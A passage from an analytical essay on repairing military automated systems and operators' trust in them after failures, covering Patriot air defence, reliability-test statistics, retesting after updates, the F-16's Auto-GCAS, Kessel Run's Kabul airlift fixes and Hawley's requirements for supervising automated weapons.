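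Counting delay as a risk is correct in principle, since *D* belongs in the calculation as much as *M* does. Written refusals could also help by recording doubts that officers might otherwise keep to themselves. But if officers have to justify refusals in writing and can approve with less effort, some will approve systems they distrust. The limit on repeated reviews has a similar weakness. Patriot's risk changed without any change to its equipment, because the Army began to use it in a different mode, among many more friendly aircraft and with less experienced crews. The effect of the limit in such a case would depend largely on whether reviewers counted those changes as a new use.

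The new command has promised to let combat performance decide which systems survive, but combat, though the most realistic test, is often badly recorded. The Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode because of its combat results in 1991. Yet it had few reliable records of how many Scuds the missiles had destroyed, and it paid little attention to reports of friendly aircraft they had nearly hit.

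## Restoring trust that the system deserves

After a failure, a force may have to repair both the system and the operators' trust in it. Engineers can make the system more trustworthy by removing the fault, and instructors can raise operators' trust by explaining what happened. One can happen without the other, so operators may keep avoiding a system that works again or return to one that still has the fault.

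Explaining why a system might err can by itself raise trust in it. In an early series of experiments, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students use an automated aid to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it.

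### From finding the cause to returning authority

Operators' trust is more likely to end up calibrated if the repair comes before the reassurance. The work has five steps, and each needs different evidence:

1. Engineers find the cause. The best evidence is a failure they can produce and stop at will by adding and removing the suspected trigger.
2. They fix it. They need to show that the trigger no longer causes the failure and that the change has not broken anything else.
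3. Testers who did not build the fix retest the whole system, with ordinary crews, in the conditions where the force will use it.
4. Instructors tell operators what failed, when it could happen again and what to do about it. The evidence to look for is behaviour in a simulator, where crews should doubt the system in bad conditions and rely on it in good ones. Higher trust ratings are not enough.
5. Commanders return authority in stages. Each stage needs a good record from the stage before, and a rule, agreed in advance, for when the system loses authority again.

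Finding the cause makes the later steps much easier. If a fault makes a system fail on 1 mission in 1,000, the unrepaired system would still complete 100 missions without a failure about 90 per cent of the time, so 100 clean missions are weak evidence that a repair worked. If engineers know the trigger and can make the old version fail every time, a few runs of the repaired version under that trigger are enough. The Patriot's 1991 clock error, for example, grew predictably with running time, so one long run of the corrected software would have been good evidence that the correction worked. Investigators of NORAD's 1979 false alert could not test a repair this way because they never managed to reproduce the failure.

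An air-defence battery might regain authority in stages, first recording what it would have done, then recommending shots, then firing with an operator's consent, and finally firing unless an operator objects. The recording stage is safe and quickly produces hundreds of cases involving friendly aircraft, but hardly any involving ballistic missiles, so testers have to use simulations or target missiles for those.

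### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a commander wants evidence that a system works at least 99 per cent of the time. If its true reliability is exactly 99 per cent, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. A less reliable system would have an even smaller chance, so engineers say that 299 trials without a failure show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. The probability that the system is that reliable also depends on what people knew before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

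Demonstrating reliability *R* with confidence *C* requires ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*) trials without a failure, rounded up. A test plan that allows one failure requires more trials.

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if the plan allows one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A system can exceed the requirement and still fail the test. One that is 99.5 per cent reliable has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A supplier whose system fails will want to try again, sometimes with good reason. But a system that is only 99 per cent reliable has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Testers therefore have to count every attempt made since engineers last changed the system.

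Operators' trust can return long before this evidence is available. In the trust-updating model described earlier, 12 successes after one failure brought trust back to 0.80. Twelve trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a system is at least 78 per cent reliable. That may be enough for a system that recommends taking shelter, but it is far too low for an armed robot among friendly soldiers, which in the earlier example had to behave correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

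The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers use 299 frames from one ten-second video, they have tested the recogniser on only one vehicle on one day, which is closer to one trial than to 299.

Even 299 independent trials show how reliable a system is only in the conditions tested. A recogniser that never errs in clear weather would pass any number of clear-weather trials, however badly it did in snow. Showing 99 per cent reliability separately in five kinds of weather would take 1,495 trials, and an enemy can create conditions that no tester thought of. The Excalibur shell exceeded its required reliability in operational tests years before Russian jamming ruined its accuracy.

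In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that the performance of data-driven systems in real use is "necessarily lower" than tests suggest, because any dataset covers only part of the world. "Necessarily" is too strong, since testers can make a trial harder than ordinary use. But the study's practical questions are the right ones for a retest: how far performance falls outside the laboratory, whether an adversary can make it fall further, and when the data will be out of date.

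### Why an update weakens the old evidence

After an update, earlier test results apply only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. With hand-written software, engineers can often confine a change to a few instructions and check what depends on them. Retraining a model can change any of its parameters, so the model may lose an ability that engineers didn't intend to change.

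Suppose engineers put the chance that a small software correction has introduced a new fault at 5 per cent, and that such a fault would make the system fail in 1 trial in 10. After 22 trials without a failure, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.5 per cent. If they put the chance at 30 per cent for a retrained model, because they don't know what retraining has changed, they need 42 such trials to reach the same level. These numbers are invented, and a rarer failure would require many more trials in both cases.

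Scripted trials are especially likely to miss new faults. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when a test went off-script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for. The Defense Science Board had earlier recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises" (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, 2006). Adding such surprises to a retest would make it more informative.

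AI tools now make updates faster to write, which gives testers more work. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions and subjects AI-written code to the same review and security testing as code that people write. Pentagon organisations must also keep measuring the performance of AI-enabled systems in operation. This can reveal that a model is getting worse, but it works best for systems that act often. American Patriot units fired only 11 times in the opening phase of the 2003 war, too few for monitoring to detect anything but a very large change.

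### What to tell operators

Explanations and warnings could do more than raise or lower operators' trust if they made clear when to doubt a system. The Army's 1991 message to Patriot crews was too vague to do this.

Recent evidence suggests that general warnings have limited effects. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, each participant received one of five introductions to the AI model. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the model's answer.

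The researchers compared participants' trust in the individual predictions with six measures of the model's performance. The group that learned of the weakness differed from the group without examples in how closely trust matched performance, but only on three measures. Whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples made no detectable difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they hear beforehand. Which of five sets of lesions a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introduction explained a further 3 per cent. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured the match. They compared each rating with the model's performance, which usually depended on the set, so the match would have differed between sets even if every participant had rated trust at 70 per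 cent. The two effects were much closer in the ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4 per cent of the variation and the introduction another 5.4 per cent.

These participants were members of the public who never learned which predictions were right, so the result may not apply to a crew that trains with feedback. Still, this result and the camouflage experiments give a force little reason to expect a briefing alone to calibrate trust. Having operators commit to their own answer before they see the machine's may help more. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to do this relied less on wrong advice. This takes time, so it would suit an intelligence analyst better than a missile crew.

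### The F-16 that flies itself away from the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is a well-studied case in which engineers gained pilots' trust mainly by changing the machine. It prevents crashes in which a pilot faints or loses track of which way is up and flies a working aircraft into the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain, using calculations rather than AI in today's sense. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands back control.

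Engineers developed Auto-GCAS in the 1980s, but F-16s did not receive it until the 2010s. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, treats the delay as a case of distrust. Its other case is a Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in the Gulf of Mexico in 2015, killing 11 people, after a disoriented crew set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. Distrust was not the only reason for the Auto-GCAS delay. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out the aircraft's flight hours. When he included them, the case for the system became clear.

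Pilots were wary of a collision avoidance system that could take control from them, and they could switch it off. Earlier systems only sounded warnings, which could not help an unconscious pilot and were often false alarms. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the ground third.

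To find out when pilots would consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The system had to act within the "nuisance budget", the interval between the moment when an automatic pull-up would stop being a nuisance and the last moment when it could still clear the ground.

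Lyons and colleagues then surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The main reason they gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, two arrows on the cockpit display that moved together as a pull-up approached, and its use of the manoeuvre pilots learn in training. In Lee and See's terms, the pilots had evidence of both performance and process, which should make trust more robust.

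The evidence is qualitative, and some of the researchers worked for organisations that had helped develop or test the system. In a related study of the engineers' views, Niedober (2014) credits the close fit between the engineers' culture and the test pilots'. Ordinary pilots might have been harder to convince, because they had not watched the system being built. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) asked F-16 pilots in the field about stories and reputation as well as their own experience.

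Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If every pull-up were an independent trial, this would show a reliability of at least 99.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the flights averaged about 16 pull-ups each, and those on the same flight shared an aircraft, a day's weather and perhaps a stretch of terrain. Counting each flight as a single trial lowers the figure to 97 per cent. The best estimate of what the tests showed lies between these figures, and it applies only to the kinds of terrain and manoeuvre tested.

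The Air Force also introduced the system gradually. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that after the research flights, a test squadron would run separate production flights before the system went to the fleet. The magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that installation began in 2013 and that the squadron has since kept testing fixes for problems pilots find in the field.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-16, reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, perhaps because it is more recent. In one case an instructor saw his student's aircraft pull out of a dive and could not tell whether the student or the system had done it. The cockpit recording later showed that the student had lost consciousness. These counts are good evidence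 that the system works, but like the accident data that Mapes corrected, they lack a denominator. Estimating reliability would also require the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent.

Success could still lead to overtrust. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them, and might use the arrows to judge how low they can go. But if the system prevents 98 per cent of these crashes, as its designers intended, pilots would have to get into such danger 50 times as often for as many to die as without it. If it prevented 80 per cent, five times as often would be enough.

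Weapons will seldom be as easy to repair or trust as a system that pulls an aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground. That system does not face an enemy that moves or tries to deceive it, and testers can create the dangerous situation hundreds of times. An unnecessary pull-up also usually does little harm, while an unnecessary missile launch may kill a friendly pilot.

### Overnight repairs during the Kabul airlift

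During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned arrival and departure times with a tool built by its own software unit, Kessel Run. The published account does not suggest that the tool used AI in today's sense. According to *Machine Failing*, the operation grew to 2,627 flights and carried more than 120,000 people. This was more than the tool was built to handle, and the tool began to have trouble loading.

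Within 12 hours, the developers had made several fixes based on reports from the people planning the flights. They tested each change in a separate copy of the system, and liaison officers told them what users needed most. In 1991, corrected software had taken ten days after its release to reach Patriot crews at Dhahran. The earlier attempt to modernise the Air Force's planning software began under a 2006 contract and still involved users very little a decade later.

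Fixing a fault quickly could help trust in ways that a later, better fix cannot. Planners who see a fault disappear overnight have less time to get used to working around it. They also learn that reporting a fault gets results, unlike the sailors who disabled their touch screens and carried on. Nobody measured the planners' trust, so this benefit is plausible but unproven. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, said that repairs on this scale would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product. His view is credible, though he had an interest in the method's success.

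Speed was also safer here than it would be for a missile battery. *Machine Failing* notes that a planning error might have sent an aircraft off without a tanker to refuel it and forced it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. This would have been serious, but people could have noticed many such errors before take-off. Twelve hours is enough for a trial run of new planning software, but hardly enough for 299 realistic trials of a weapon unless testers can run them in a simulator they have good reason to trust.

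### Hawley's three requirements

Hawley drew on his decades with Patriot to set out three requirements for the prudent use of highly automated weapons:

- Users must accept that the system can be wrong. Their trust should grow step by step through experience, and should depend on the situation.
- Operators need real expertise, which they gain from hands-on training with "tough cases". Drills that crews learn by rote leave them as brittle as the software.
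- Developers must be able to go back and change the design after people have tried it, instead of moving in one direction from requirements to fielding.

The three requirements support one another. Crews cannot learn when to doubt a system unless their training includes its failures, and that knowledge is of limited use if nobody can change the design. The changes to Patriot after 2003 met the first requirement better than the other two.

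Hawley doubts that even a force that met all three could rely on its operators to catch the machine's errors. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" and writes that he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. Kroll and Berzins also list reasons human supervisors often fail, including confusion about which mode a system is in and the loss of skills that operators seldom practise. But they consider the resulting bias towards the machine's answer manageable if designers understand how it arises in each kind of system.

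The disagreement matters when a commander decides how much a human supervisor adds to a repaired system. Suppose a battery makes 10 wrong decisions to fire in 1,000. If its crew stops nine of them, one mistaken shot remains, but if it stops only two, eight remain. Commanders can find out how many errors a crew will catch only by inserting errors into exercises without warning. Until they have done so, Hawley's doubt is a reason to base the return of authority on the machine's own record and to treat the crew as an extra safeguard of unknown reliability.

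Training can still help. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one, which implies that a better-trained crew can make some difference. Experts can also decide in advance when to switch to a more cautious mode, which does not require them to react within seconds.

### What stands in the way of repair

Secrecy can stop people from learning what failed. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot's performance is classified, and Hawley and colleagues could publish only a few extracts. An enemy who knows the conditions that make a system fail can try to create them, which is a good reason for secrecy. But operators need to know the same conditions to judge how far to trust the system. A force can sometimes tell crews what to do without giving the technical reason, as with a rule to restart a computer every eight hours, but outside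 researchers then cannot check whether the rule is sufficient.

When a supplier controls the code or training data, the military may have to wait for the supplier to investigate a failure, and the supplier has an interest in finding that its product was not at fault. Kessel Run's developers could start on a repair at once because Kessel Run belonged to the Air Force. The supplier of a commercial language model may also replace the version that the military tested, which makes the earlier test results weaker evidence of how the system will perform, even if no user notices a change.

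The Pentagon's September instruction requires software projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software, which should make it easier to trace a fault to its origin. But the data themselves are more useful than a record of which dataset a supplier used, because an investigator who wants to know whether a recogniser was trained on pictures of vehicles in snow has to look at the pictures. Kroll and Berzins wrote in 2022 that the arguments engineers use to justify confidence in AI systems were still ad hoc, so even complete records would not settle how much evidence is enough to justify that confidence.

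Independent retesting also requires staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would remove about half the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Each update or retrained model gives the office more to check. A smaller office could still do good work if the services tested their own systems well and it only had to check the results, but the services want their programmes to succeed. If the office has not regained those staff, it will have to examine fewer systems or accept evidence from fewer conditions, and operators will have less independent evidence to base their trust on.
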